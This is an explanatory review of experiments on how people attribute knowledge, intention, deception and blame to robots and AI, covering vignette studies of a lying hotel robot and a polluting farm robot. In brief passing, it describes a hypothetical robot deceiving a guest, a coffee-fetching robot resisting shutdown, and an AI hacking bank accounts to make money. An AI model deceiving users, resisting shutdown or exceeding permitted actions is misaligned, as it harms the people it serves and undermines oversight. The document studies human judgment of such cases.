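# How people attribute mental states, intentions and deception to AI and robots: what experiments show

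## What it means to attribute a mental state, and how experiments test it

To attribute a mental state to an agent is to say or assume that it has one, such as knowing something, wanting something or intending to do something. People do this with machines as well as with one another. Psychologists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out when people attribute mental states to machines, which states they are willing to attribute and how seriously they mean it. These experiments study human judgment and cannot settle whether any machine has mental states.

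In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave readers a story about Ken, an advanced robot that staffs the reception desk of a London hotel. On Monday afternoons the manager does paperwork in her office and does not want visitors. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but replies that she is not in the hotel. Anyone who says that Ken knew where she was, intended to deceive the guest, lied or deserves blame has gone beyond what a bystander could observe, which is a robot saying something false to a guest.

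People also attribute mental states to each other. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) tried to agree on a vocabulary for the field, starting from the point that nobody can directly observe another person's thoughts or intentions. They define mentalizing as the ability to attribute such states, and 90 per cent of their expert panel accepted the definition.

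Folk psychology is the everyday way of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, include in it loose generalisations (tired people are irritable) and widely held opinions about kinds of things, such as that robots do not have minds. So one person's folk psychology can contain both the habit of saying that a robot "wants" to get past and the conviction that robots cannot want anything.

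### Three ways to predict a car

Suppose a self-driving car signals left as it nears a junction, and a pedestrian needs to predict what it will do next. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for doing this, which he called stances.

A pedestrian who takes the physical stance predicts what the car will do from its physical condition and the laws of nature. For example, if water has got into the lamp housing, the pedestrian predicts that the light will fail. In principle, someone could predict the whole turn this way, from voltages and tyre friction, but the calculation is far too complex to do, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns.

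People who take the design stance predict a thing's behaviour from what its makers built it to do. If a car's software is designed to turn on the left indicator before a left turn, someone who sees that indicator flashing can predict the turn. They don't need to know how the car is wired, but they assume that everything works, so the prediction fails if the indicator is stuck on.

The intentional stance treats the car as having beliefs and desires. The car wants to reach the station and believes the road ahead is closed, so it will turn left; it has seen the pedestrian and does not want to hit anyone, so it will wait before turning. These predictions assume that the car is rational. The pedestrian works out the most sensible action given the car's goals, constraints and information, and expects the car to take it. The pedestrian can still predict what a car with an outdated map will do if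 they know about the map, but may not be able to predict a car with badly designed priorities, even when no part of it is broken.

Dennett's example was a chess computer. The best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design, so a human opponent did better to look for the strongest move and expect the computer to play it. Dennett thought the choice of stance was purely practical. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. The intentional stance does not always improve prediction. As Thellman and Ziemke observe, saying that a thermostat wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the room has cooled overnight predicts nothing that the ordinary description of a thermostat does not.

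Dennett called something an intentional system if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict its behaviour. This definition, in Dennett's words, "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires". The predictions are the same whether we say the system has beliefs or an information store. Researchers who study robots adopted the term, but they also want to know what is going on in the people who ascribe beliefs and desires to robots, a question Dennett could leave aside.

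### What people say, what they believe and what is true

Thellman and Ziemke complain that published studies conflate several questions, which they separate. In Ken's case, the attribution question is which mental states people ascribe to Ken, for instance by saying that Ken knew the manager was in. The belief question is whether those same people think Ken has a mind. The reality question is whether Ken has one.

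A person may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then, when asked directly, deny that it has a mind. Similarly, viewers who see Donald Duck chase two chipmunks that are stealing his popcorn explain the chase by his anger, though no adult among them thinks the drawing is angry. Researchers who ask only "Does this robot have a mind?" in a questionnaire will therefore miss much of how people make sense of a robot in front of them.

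Researchers have studied the belief question much less than the attribution question. *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 47 of 66 Swedish-speaking participants picked the statement that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions. Sixteen said they did not know, and three said that robots have them. These results do not show how many of the 47 would say, at a junction, that the car wants to turn left.

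Thellman and Ziemke also ask whether attributing mental states to a robot helps people predict what it will do. In 2019 they judged that hardly anyone had tested this, and they proposed borrowing the false-belief task from developmental psychology. In this task, the participant watches an agent see an object in one place. The object is moved while the agent is away, and the participant predicts what the agent will do when it returns. To predict correctly, the participant must attribute to the agent a belief that the participant knows is false. With a robot as the agent, the task would show which belief a person attributes to it and whether that attribution yields a correct prediction, without any mention of minds.

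Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, disputes a clear separation between attribution and belief, arguing that attributing a mental state to a robot is itself a belief about the robot. To attribute to Ken the thought that the manager is in her office is to believe that Ken has that thought. Attribution can't consist of uttering a sentence or ticking a box, because people often attribute mental states silently. Someone who uses the words without the belief is not attributing the state. They may believe only that it exists within a story, as with the duck, or they may be supposing it in order to make a prediction.

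This is partly a dispute over whether "attribute" means saying that a robot has a mental state or believing that it does. Attribution without belief is common in the first sense and impossible by definition in the second. But the objection also matters for the experiments, because participants who tick "the robot knew" could believe it, be playing along with a fiction, or just find it a handy summary. Datteri notes that few studies of human-robot interaction have tried to distinguish these cases.

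### The evidence and its weak points

The largest survey of the field, *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022), collates 155 empirical studies from several disciplines. Across these studies, people attribute mental states least readily to computers, more readily to robots and most readily to humans, though the pattern seems to depend on whether the machine interacts socially. Attribution also varies with the person's age and motivation, and with the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. The reviewers also found conflicting results, which they traced to differences in how attribution was measured, since people's self-reports do not always match their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity.

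Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for valid and reliable self-report instruments for measuring mental-state attribution to humanoid robots. They kept 11 and concluded that the field has no standard instrument. (Ratings of a machine's general capacity to think or feel, which psychologists call mind perception, are a related measure but do not cover particular states.) So it matters a good deal how researchers obtained each result. Most of the evidence comes from four methods.

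Vignette experiments give people a short story, varied in one or more details, and ask questions about it. The story of Ken is one; in another version Ken is an experienced human employee and the rest stays the same. The method's great strength is that a difference in the answers can come only from the changed detail or from chance. Its weakness is that participants judge a description. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, point out that such answers reflect how people think about a behaviour in the abstract, not how they react when a robot does it in front of them. The wording can also suggest the answer. In Kneer's story, Ken "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" she is in her office, so a reader who accepts the story has accepted two mental states before the first question.

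Researchers can instead ask people to explain a robot's behaviour in their own words, then count how many explanations are mentalistic ("it wanted to get past") and how many are mechanistic ("its sensor picked up the wall"). This avoids suggesting mental terms to participants, but the terms they choose are hard to interpret. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, remarked in 1979 that people may need mental terms to say reasonably briefly what they know about a machine's state. So a participant who says "it wanted to" may have chosen the phrase because it is short.

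In a forced-choice study, participants pick one of two descriptions. The best-known questionnaire of this type shows photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In one item, iCub receives three coins and looks at them, and participants choose between "iCub thinks it deserves more" and "iCub is counting". The answers are easy to score and compare. However, as Schellen and Wykowska note, the items show only one robot, and people judge robots of different builds very differently. The results also depend on which descriptions the researchers offer. Thellman and Ziemke cite experiments by Fiala and colleagues in which people could say that a robot either "identified" or "knew" the location of a box. People preferred "identified", which does not attribute a mental state to the robot.

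Brain imaging provides evidence that does not depend on how people choose to describe a robot. In one study that Schellen and Wykowska describe, participants interacted with the same robotic avatar under two instructions. Brain regions involved in mentalizing were more active when participants believed that a person controlled the avatar than when they believed a program did. However, more activity in a region does not show whether the participant took the avatar to know something, to want something or to be bluffing. Thellman and Ziemke also question the conclusion of some imaging researchers that participants who were told their opponent was a machine did not take the intentional stance. The instruction changes what people believe about the opponent's mind, but a chess player can believe that a computer has no mind and still ask what it is trying to do.

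### Reading the numbers

In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) showed 49 people pictures of a car in eight traffic situations, with a short description of each. Twenty-six people saw a driver at the wheel, and the other 23 saw an empty driver's seat. In this between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version, and the researchers compare the groups. Participants therefore cannot adjust their answer about the driverless car to match one they have just given about the human driver. However, the two groups may differ by chance, so the design needs a fair number of people.

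Participants rated how intentional the car's behaviour was on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The average was 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without. Although both averages were near the middle of the scale, many individual ratings were far from it. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average, was about 2.3 in both groups. Many studies use the same kind of scale to measure agreement with a statement, where 1 means complete disagreement and 7 complete agreement.

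The gap of a tenth of a point was not statistically significant (p = 0.651). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

Significance says nothing about whether an effect is big enough to care about, since a trivial difference becomes significant once enough people take part. For that, many of these studies report partial eta squared. Take the variation in the ratings, leave out whatever the study's other factors account for, and partial eta squared is the share of the remainder that goes with the factor in question:

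partial η² = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

Partial eta squared runs from 0 to 1, and by a common rule of thumb 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Readers can calculate it from the F statistic that papers report. For a comparison of two conditions, it equals F divided by the sum of F and the second number in the brackets after the F.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot that handed an object straight over with one that playfully tricked the recipient during the handover. The trick had a significant effect on ratings of both deception and competence. It accounted for about half of the variation in how deceptive people found the robot (effect size 0.52), but only about 6% of the variation in how competent they found it (F(1, 87) = 5.82, which gives 5.82 ÷ 92.82, or about 0.06).

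The last point matters most for comparisons of humans with robots, because so many of them end in "no significant difference". That phrase means that the study failed to detect a difference, not that the groups are the same. The averages and spreads that Petrovych and colleagues report would roughly fit any true difference from the driverless car scoring about 0.4 points lower to its scoring about 0.6 points higher. This range is probably too narrow, because it treats each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people. Four of the 23 people in the driverless group also said they had not noticed that the car had no driver, which would tend to pull the two averages together. To show that two groups are alike, researchers have to say beforehand how small a difference would be negligible, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

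An overall average can also hide differences. When the car did something undesirable, participants rated the behaviour as more intentional if the car had no driver (3.71) than if it had one (2.97), and the difference was significant. Participants who judged the driverless car also agreed less with one another, scoring 0.80 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, while the other group scored 0.96.

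## Whether a robot knew of the harm, and whether it wanted it

Suppose a farm robot spreads a fertilizer that poisons the local groundwater. Someone who blames the robot might think it knew this would happen (foreknowledge), wanted it to happen (desire), or spread the fertilizer in order to make it happen (intention). A person can attribute one of these states to the robot while denying the other two.

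An agent has foreknowledge of a result if it correctly believes, before acting, that the action will cause that result. Desire is wanting the result. An agent can have one without the other, as when a dentist knows that the drill will hurt but does not want it to, or a gambler wants to win but does not know whether he will. To intend a result is to act in order to bring it about. Giffin and Lombrozo, in *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, describe intention in criminal statutes as a combination of foreknowledge and desire, in which the person believes that an action will cause a result and wants that result.

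Agents also intend the steps they need to reach a goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. By this definition, the robot intends everything it must do to succeed, which includes getting the beans, working the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off first. If it also wears out the carpet, that is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well without the damage. The polluted groundwater is a side effect in the same sense, since the farm robot's goal is a bigger harvest.

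### The legal ladder

Most crimes in the United States require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. Giffin and Lombrozo illustrate this with two examples. Annette lights a small fire in her backyard so that it will spread and burn down the house next door, and it does. Blane lights an identical fire to get rid of some brush, and it spreads by accident. In California, Annette could be guilty of arson and go to prison for three to eight years. Blane could be guilty of a lesser offence and face anything from a fine to six years in prison.

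The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute first drafted in 1962 and most US states have drawn on, distinguishes four grades of culpability. Applied to the house next door, they are:

- Purposely: burning the house is the person's conscious object, as it is Annette's.
- Knowingly: the person only wants to clear the brush, but is aware that the house is practically certain to catch fire.
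- Recklessly: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the fire will spread, and lights it anyway.
- Negligently: the person is unaware of that risk, but should have been aware of it.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Each grade of culpability includes those below it, so a prosecutor can prove recklessness by proving knowledge. The Model Penal Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", a narrower meaning than the everyday one.

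Purpose requires an aim, knowledge requires near-certainty that harm will result, and recklessness requires awareness of a risk, but negligence requires none of these. Someone could therefore call a robot negligent without attributing any awareness to it, though they would be assuming that it was capable of noticing the risk.

Ordinary people make some of these distinctions better than others. In the studies Giffin and Lombrozo review, people could reliably tell purpose from knowledge, and recklessness from negligence. But participants in a study by Shen and colleagues did only slightly better than chance at telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct. An experiment that asks whether a robot "knew" about a harm may therefore also measure judgments of recklessness.

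### The fertilizer experiment

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked whether people attribute a guilty mind to robots as readily as to humans and companies. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished in under 15 seconds.

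Participants read about Shill & Co., a company that grows fruit and vegetables. Jarvis manages its potato fields, and this year he uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield. As a side effect, the fertilizer pollutes the groundwater in the area.

Stuart and Kneer varied three details of the story. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. The story said either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this". In one ending, a dry season left the fertilizer undiluted and many people became seriously ill, while in the other, heavy rain diluted it and nobody suffered. Each participant read one of the twelve resulting versions, with about 43 people per version.

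Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how much they agreed with the statements "Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater" and "Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater".

Stuart and Kneer included the company for comparison. People regularly blame companies, though it is controversial whether companies have mental states, and the *Model Penal Code* counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant. In a preprint of the study, Stuart and Kneer predicted that participants would blame the human most, the company less and the robot least. They also expected participants to be most reluctant to say that the robot knew.

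Under the Code, if Jarvis knows about the side effect, he pollutes the groundwater knowingly. He is at most reckless about people's health, because whether anyone falls ill depends on the weather. Stuart and Kneer say that he knowingly runs a risk, but their questions about knowledge and desire concerned the pollution.

The table gives effect sizes (partial eta squared) and p-values for the four ratings. The first three columns show main effects, each the effect of one factor averaged over the others. The last column shows an interaction, which tests whether the effect of the outcome depends on who Jarvis is.

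| Rating | Human, company or robot | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill | Agent type × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.001 (p = 0.758) | 0.189 (p < 0.001) | 0.018 (p = 0.002) | 0.025 (p = 0.002) |
| Blame | 0.038 (p < 0.001) | 0.219 (p < 0.001) | 0.002 (p = 0.295) | 0.040 (p < 0.001) |
| "Knew" | 0.009 (p = 0.103) | 0.574 (p < 0.001) | 0.002 (p = 0.328) | 0.009 (p = 0.102) |
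| "Wanted" | 0.006 (p = 0.227) | 0.132 (p < 0.001) | 0.000 (p = 0.877) | 0.003 (p = 0.452) |

Whether Jarvis knew of the harm had by far the biggest effect on every rating. Agent type had no significant main effect on ratings of knowledge or desire, so the results did not support the prediction that participants would hold back from saying the robot knew. Participants may still have seen the three agents differently, but any average difference was probably small.

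Participants who read that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater agreed, on average, that he "knew", and those who read that he did not know disagreed. This was true of the human, the company and the robot, regardless of the weather in the story. Ratings of "wanted" were also higher when Jarvis knew, but they stayed below the midpoint of the scale in all twelve versions, so participants generally rejected the idea that he wanted to pollute the groundwater.

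Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot did it. They blamed the company about as much as the human, but blamed the robot somewhat less than either, except when it did not know and nobody fell ill. Participants' general attitudes to robots, such as finding them fascinating or worrying, did not predict their answers.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a similar split among participants in the United States, Japan and Germany who judged human and robot pilots. How wrong they thought the action was did not differ significantly between the two pilots (p = 0.207). They held the robot much less responsible than the human (effect size 0.16), although its average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint.

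### The inverse outcome effect

A drunk driver who hits a child usually gets more blame than one who was just as drunk but got home safely. Stuart and Kneer found this pattern for the human and the company when Jarvis did not know about the pollution. They found the reverse for the robot, which participants blamed less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect.

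Ratings of knowledge showed a similar pattern. When Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants agreed less strongly that the robot "knew" than that the human did (p = 0.027). When nobody fell ill, the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.910). This is strange, because whether people later fell ill cannot change what the robot knew when it chose the fertilizer.

The interaction in the table is clearly significant for blame, so the outcome probably affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the human and the company. But the same interaction could arise if harm raised blame for the human and the company and left the robot's blame unchanged. To show that harm lowers blame for a robot, we have to compare the robot's blame across outcomes. That comparison gave p = 0.047 when the robot knew, just under the conventional threshold, and p = 0.078 when it did not. Neither result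 would pass the threshold of 0.025 set by a standard correction for testing the same idea twice. Both point in the same direction, though, which is some reason to take the effect seriously.

The evidence about knowledge is weaker. The experiment did not establish that the outcome affects knowledge ratings differently for robots, because the interaction was not significant (p = 0.102). Ratings of the robot's knowledge apparently fell when people became ill (p = 0.053). The sentence that reports this figure refers to blame, but it appears among the results for knowledge, and the p-value for blame was 0.047. Stuart and Kneer saw a similar pattern in the average ratings for desire, but it was not significant.

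In a study cited by Stuart and Kneer, however, Hong found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and that the gap widened as the harm increased.

Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants were looking for a responsible human. When a robot causes serious harm, people want someone to answer for it, and a robot cannot pay compensation or serve a sentence. By playing down what the robot knew and how much blame it deserves, people signal that they are still looking for a culprit. When nobody has suffered, there is nothing to answer for, so people can blame the robot freely. This last claim doesn't quite fit the data, since participants blamed the robot significantly less than the human even when it knew and nobody fell ill.

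The preprint includes two other explanations. One is that people use blame to teach, so they blame a lucky robot to make it more careful next time, but after real harm they blame the human whose behaviour they most want to change. The other is that people use blame to deter others. Publicly unplugging a guilty robot would not deter other robots, so people look for a human whose punishment might deter other humans. The experiment cannot decide between these explanations because participants rated only Jarvis, so their answers would not show whether they moved blame from the robot to a human.

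People plausibly adjust their judgments of a mental state to get the result they want. Giffin and Lombrozo describe a study by Mueller and colleagues about an employer whose worker was injured. When participants learned that the worker could collect more money only if the employer had intended the harm, they overwhelmingly said that he had. When they were later asked to classify the employer's state of mind, most correctly chose knowledge, recklessness or negligence, depending on the version they had read. Perhaps people who say that a harmful robot knew less are also adjusting their judgment to get the result they want, but by understating the mental state instead of overstating it.

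A more recent study fits the explanation less well. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who instructs an AI to generate money, which the AI does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants blamed the AI much more than the user (78 against 45), even though there was real harm and an obvious human to hold responsible. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Participants then rated the user as less of a cause of the losses, but their rating of the AI did not fall. If people play down a machine's role in order to reach the humans behind it, we might have expected the AI's rating to fall too. However, the user in this story had asked for something innocent. Money was also lost in every version, so the study does not test whether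 a better outcome would have changed the AI's share of the blame.

Stuart and Kneer worry about robots learning from this kind of human feedback. A robot that gets less blame when its actions do more harm could learn to prefer situations in which it is more likely to hurt people. If the effect is real, this would be a serious problem, so the experiment is worth repeating with more people per version.

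### Whether participants only repeated the story

Half of the participants read "Jarvis knows this" and were then asked whether Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater. Those who agreed may have shown only that they had read the story. Stuart and Kneer themselves say that the huge effect on knowledge ratings can serve as a manipulation check, a test of whether participants noticed the detail that the researchers varied. But then we can't learn much from those ratings about how people see robots, because three groups read the same sentence about three different agents and reported it back.

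Other details may have encouraged participants to treat the robot like a person. It had a man's name, and according to the paper's appendix, the statements that participants rated called it "he".

Participants were free to reject the premise. Someone who thinks that machines can't know anything could have disagreed that Jarvis "knew", whatever the story said, and on average participants did not do this. But they may only have been going along with the story, like the viewers who explain Donald Duck's chase by his anger. (To find out whether participants meant "knew" literally, Stuart and Kneer also tried versions such as "knew" in scare quotes.)

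How participants used the information is better evidence. On average, they judged the robot's action wrong when it knew about the pollution and not wrong when it didn't, just as they did for the human. There was no sign that knowledge made less difference to judgments of wrongness for some agents than for others (p = 0.575). The corresponding test for blame came close to significance (p = 0.058), so there may be a small difference there. Stuart and Kneer assigned the versions at random, so the sentence about knowledge made people judge Jarvis more harshly. The text didn't tell participants that knowing about the pollution made the robot's action worse. They applied to the robot the ordinary principle that knowingly doing something harmful is worse than doing it in ignorance.

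Participants were not told whether Jarvis wanted to pollute, so their ratings of desire are informative for a similar reason. Knowledge raised the ratings of "wanted", with no detectable difference between the robot, the human and the company (p = 0.619). If participants had thought that a robot cannot want anything, its ratings should have stayed at the bottom of the scale whether it knew or not. They seem to have inferred something about what the robot wanted from what it knew. I would be cautious about this inference, because they still mostly disagreed that the robot wanted to pollute, and people who think badly of an agent may rate it worse on everything.

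None of this shows that people would credit a robot with foreknowledge if nobody had told them about it. To find that out, researchers have to describe what the machine did and let participants judge what it could foresee. Carro and Lagnado came closer by asking how far the AI and the user could each have foreseen the outcome. Participants rated the AI 68 out of 100 and the user 38. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had decided to hack the accounts. Participants again rated the AI higher when it made the decision (69 against 42), but they rated the user higher when the user had told the AI to do it (81 against 52).

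The user's higher rating makes sense, since a user who orders a hack can expect people to lose money. The AI's lower rating is harder to explain, because an AI explicitly ordered to hack bank accounts has at least as much reason to expect losses as one that comes up with the idea itself. Participants may have been judging who was in charge as well as who could foresee the losses. Foreseeability is also a weaker notion than knowledge. In law, it belongs with negligence, which concerns what an agent should have been aware of.

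### Where people refuse intentions or give them less weight

People are less willing to attribute some other mental states to robots. Mikalonytė and Kneer studied how people see paintings by AI systems. According to Stuart and Kneer's summary, people accept that such a painting can be art, but they do not consider the system an artist and are unwilling to attribute artistic intentions to it. People may find it easy to imagine a machine having the one piece of information needed to know that a fertilizer pollutes. An artistic intention involves wanting to make something of a certain kind, and participants in the fertilizer experiment were also more willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution than that it wanted it. The comparison is loose, however, because participants had read that Jarvis knew, and people don't normally want to pollute groundwater for its own sake, whereas painters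 do want to paint.

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) compared how Americans judge people and machines that do the same thing in a wide range of scenarios. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that holds for the fertilizer story, knowledge should matter less for the robot than for the human, and a bad outcome should count against the robot more. But Stuart and Kneer found that knowledge made a similar difference to how wrong people judged the action to be for all three agents, and that illness among the locals seemed to reduce the robot's blame.

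The two findings may be compatible, because knowing about a harm is different from intending it. Jarvis never aims to pollute anything, so the experiment cannot show how much weight people give to a robot's aims. Participants also read a sentence telling them the robot's state of mind. When people have to infer what a machine was trying to do, they may have little evidence except the result.

### Harm as a side effect

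People often call a side effect intentional even when nobody was aiming at it. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) told participants about a company chairman who learns that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money, and he goes ahead. The environment is harmed, and 82 per cent of participants said he had harmed it intentionally. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77 per cent of them said he had not intentionally helped the environment.

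The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, so the difference must come from whether the side effect is good or bad. Under the *Model Penal Code*, he would have harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, because harming it was not his goal. Someone who says that a robot caused harm "intentionally" may therefore mean only that it knew it would cause harm and acted anyway.

The fertilizer story has the same structure as the chairman's, with a bigger harvest in place of profits. The preprint by Stuart and Kneer lists a question about whether Jarvis "intentionally polluted the groundwater" but gives no results for that question, and the published paper omits it.

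Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, tested Knobe's effect with a human, a humanoid robot and an android, a robot that looks more like a real person. The effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot, and Kegel and Ghanem suggest that it becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. With only two robots, it is hard to be sure that human likeness made the difference. An effect can also be significant for one robot and not for another when the two differ very little, so the suggestion depends on a direct comparison between them. Kegel and Ghanem also found that existing explanations of Knobe's effect could not account for the result with the android.

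*Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a robot can raise people's ratings of its intentionality, and that the effect also appears in early, automatic brain responses. According to the paper, if robots seem more intentional when people associate them with bad actions, people may wrongly hold them morally responsible. Stuart and Kneer found the opposite for knowledge, as participants seemed to attribute less of a guilty mind to the robot when people had come to harm.

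## Recklessness and blame

In the fertilizer experiment, Jarvis either knew or did not know that he would pollute the groundwater. More often, people and machines act when harm is possible but not certain. An agent that knowingly takes such a risk without good reason is reckless. Recklessness requires less than purpose because the agent need not want the harm.

To be reckless, an agent must still be able to grasp the risk. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, illustrate this with a toaster, a toddler and an adolescent. It makes little sense to say that a toaster that started a fire should have known better than to keep running. It is doubtful whether a toddler can be reckless. An adolescent who plays with matches can be, presumably because adolescents understand that matches start fires and fires hurt people. Kneer and Stuart used this lower bar to look for the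 point at which people begin to treat a machine as an agent they can blame.

### Three versions of a farm robot

Kneer and Stuart suspected that earlier studies, including their own, had described robots in ways that suggested something close to human agency, so they varied what the robot could do. They recruited 374 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 347 who passed an attention test and a comprehension check, about 58 for each version of the story.

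Jarvis is again a robot that manages the potato fields of Shill & Co. and tries a new fertilizer. In every version, Jarvis is aware of a 20 per cent probability that the fertilizer will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. In one ending nobody is harmed, and in the other the water is polluted and many local people become seriously ill. Each participant read about one of three robots:

- The simple robot has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. It can interact with people only in limited ways and has no theory of mind, meaning that it cannot work out what people think or feel.
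- The middle robot also has the concepts of pollution and human health. It communicates in language, and it forms hypotheses about people's mental states and tests them against what it observes.
- The advanced robot can do all this and also has something like emotions. It learns "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor.

Participants rated how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew the fertilizer would endanger the health of local people. Kneer and Stuart treat this rating as a measure of recklessness, though it leaves out whether the risk was justified. Participants also rated how wrong it was for Jarvis to use the fertilizer and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They then answered similar questions about the company's decision to have Jarvis manage the fields.

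The table shows how much difference the robot's sophistication made to each rating, as partial eta squared.

| Rating | Of the robot | Of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness ("knew" of the risk) | 0.347 (p < 0.001) | 0.036 (p = 0.002) |
| Wrongness | 0.003 (p = 0.622) | 0.071 (p < 0.001) |
| Blame | 0.131 (p < 0.001) | 0.017 (p = 0.055) |

Participants gave the simple robot much lower ratings for recklessness and blame than the middle and advanced robots, whose ratings did not differ significantly. But they judged the company more reckless, and its decision more wrong, when it used the simple robot.

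Whether people fell ill had no significant main effect on any rating of the robot, and the inverse outcome effect on blame did not reappear (p = 0.418).

### What the simple robot lacks

In the earlier fertilizer experiment, participants who agreed that the robot "knew" might only have been repeating what they had read. In this experiment, all participants read that Jarvis was aware of the probability of pollution, but those who read about the simple robot did not accept that it knew about the risk to health. So people do not attribute knowledge to a robot merely because a story says it is aware.

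However, the description gave participants an obvious reason to refuse. A robot with no concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health. It is also unclear how a robot without the concept of pollution could be aware of a 20 per cent chance of it. Some participants may have resolved this contradiction by deciding that the simple robot was not aware of anything relevant.

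Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for recklessness and blame. They suggest several possible reasons. An agent may not really know that it could harm people unless it knows what harm is, which may require some understanding of pain. It may also make sense to blame only agents that could have social relationships with us, because blame is a kind of social feedback.

These are reasonable hypotheses, but the design cannot test them. The middle robot gained theory of mind, two relevant concepts and better language together, and any of these could have raised its ratings. The concepts alone might account for the ratings of knowledge. Many people would probably say that a water-testing system with detailed information about toxins and disease knew a chemical was dangerous, even if it had no idea what anyone was thinking. To find out whether they would also blame it,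 researchers would need to describe robots that have the concepts without theory of mind, and ideally the reverse.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, used this kind of design to study two other capacities. They described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, and measured outcomes such as mind perception and perceived threat. Calling the AI sentient made people see it as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the reverse. People evidently infer capacities that a description doesn't mention, so researchers running a cleaner version of the farm experiment would still have to check what else participants assumed about a robot with theory of mind.

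The advanced robot's emotions made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) later found in *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human* that people credited robots with more moral knowledge and more desire when the robots had emotional backstories. Kneer and Stuart suggest that their middle robot may already have had everything it needed to be blameworthy, so emotions would add little. The emotions they described also concerned batteries and motors more than people's suffering.

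### A wrong act and no reckless robot

Participants judged the use of the fertilizer about equally wrong whichever robot had chosen it. Kneer and Stuart find this curious. Only actions, not mere events, can be morally wrong, so people seem to regard the simple robot as enough of an agent to do something wrong but not enough of one to be reckless or deserve much blame. Kneer and Stuart point out that this would allow wrong actions for which nobody is to blame.

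People already separate wrongness from blame in everyday life. A toddler who bites another child has done something wrong, but few people would blame the toddler much. Participants may also have taken "It was wrong for Jarvis to use the new fertilizer" to mean that nobody should have put that fertilizer on the field. If so, they were judging the decision rather than Jarvis. This would fit the other experiments, where people also judged an act about equally wrong whether a human or a robot did it, but gave the robot less blame or responsibility.

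In the earlier experiment, participants did not think the robot had acted wrongly if it was unaware of the pollution. Here they thought the simple robot did not know about the danger to health, yet they judged its action as wrong as that of the robots that did know, which is harder to explain. Perhaps they thought the simple robot knew it might cause pollution, and that this was enough to make its action wrong, but did not think it knew what pollution does to people. Kneer and Stuart did not ask whether the robot knew about the possible pollution, so we cannot tell from their data.

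Participants judged the company most harshly in the condition where they thought the robot was least reckless, so they did not excuse everyone.

### Whether seeing a mind in a machine raises its blame

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested the link between seeing a mind in an AI and blaming it in three studies. In the first, 180 people each read three stories adapted from real incidents, such as one in which an AI put people of high social status first in line for Covid vaccines. They rated the AI's mind from 1 to 7, on items such as whether it could make intentional decisions or feel emotions. They then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on the mind scale was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI.

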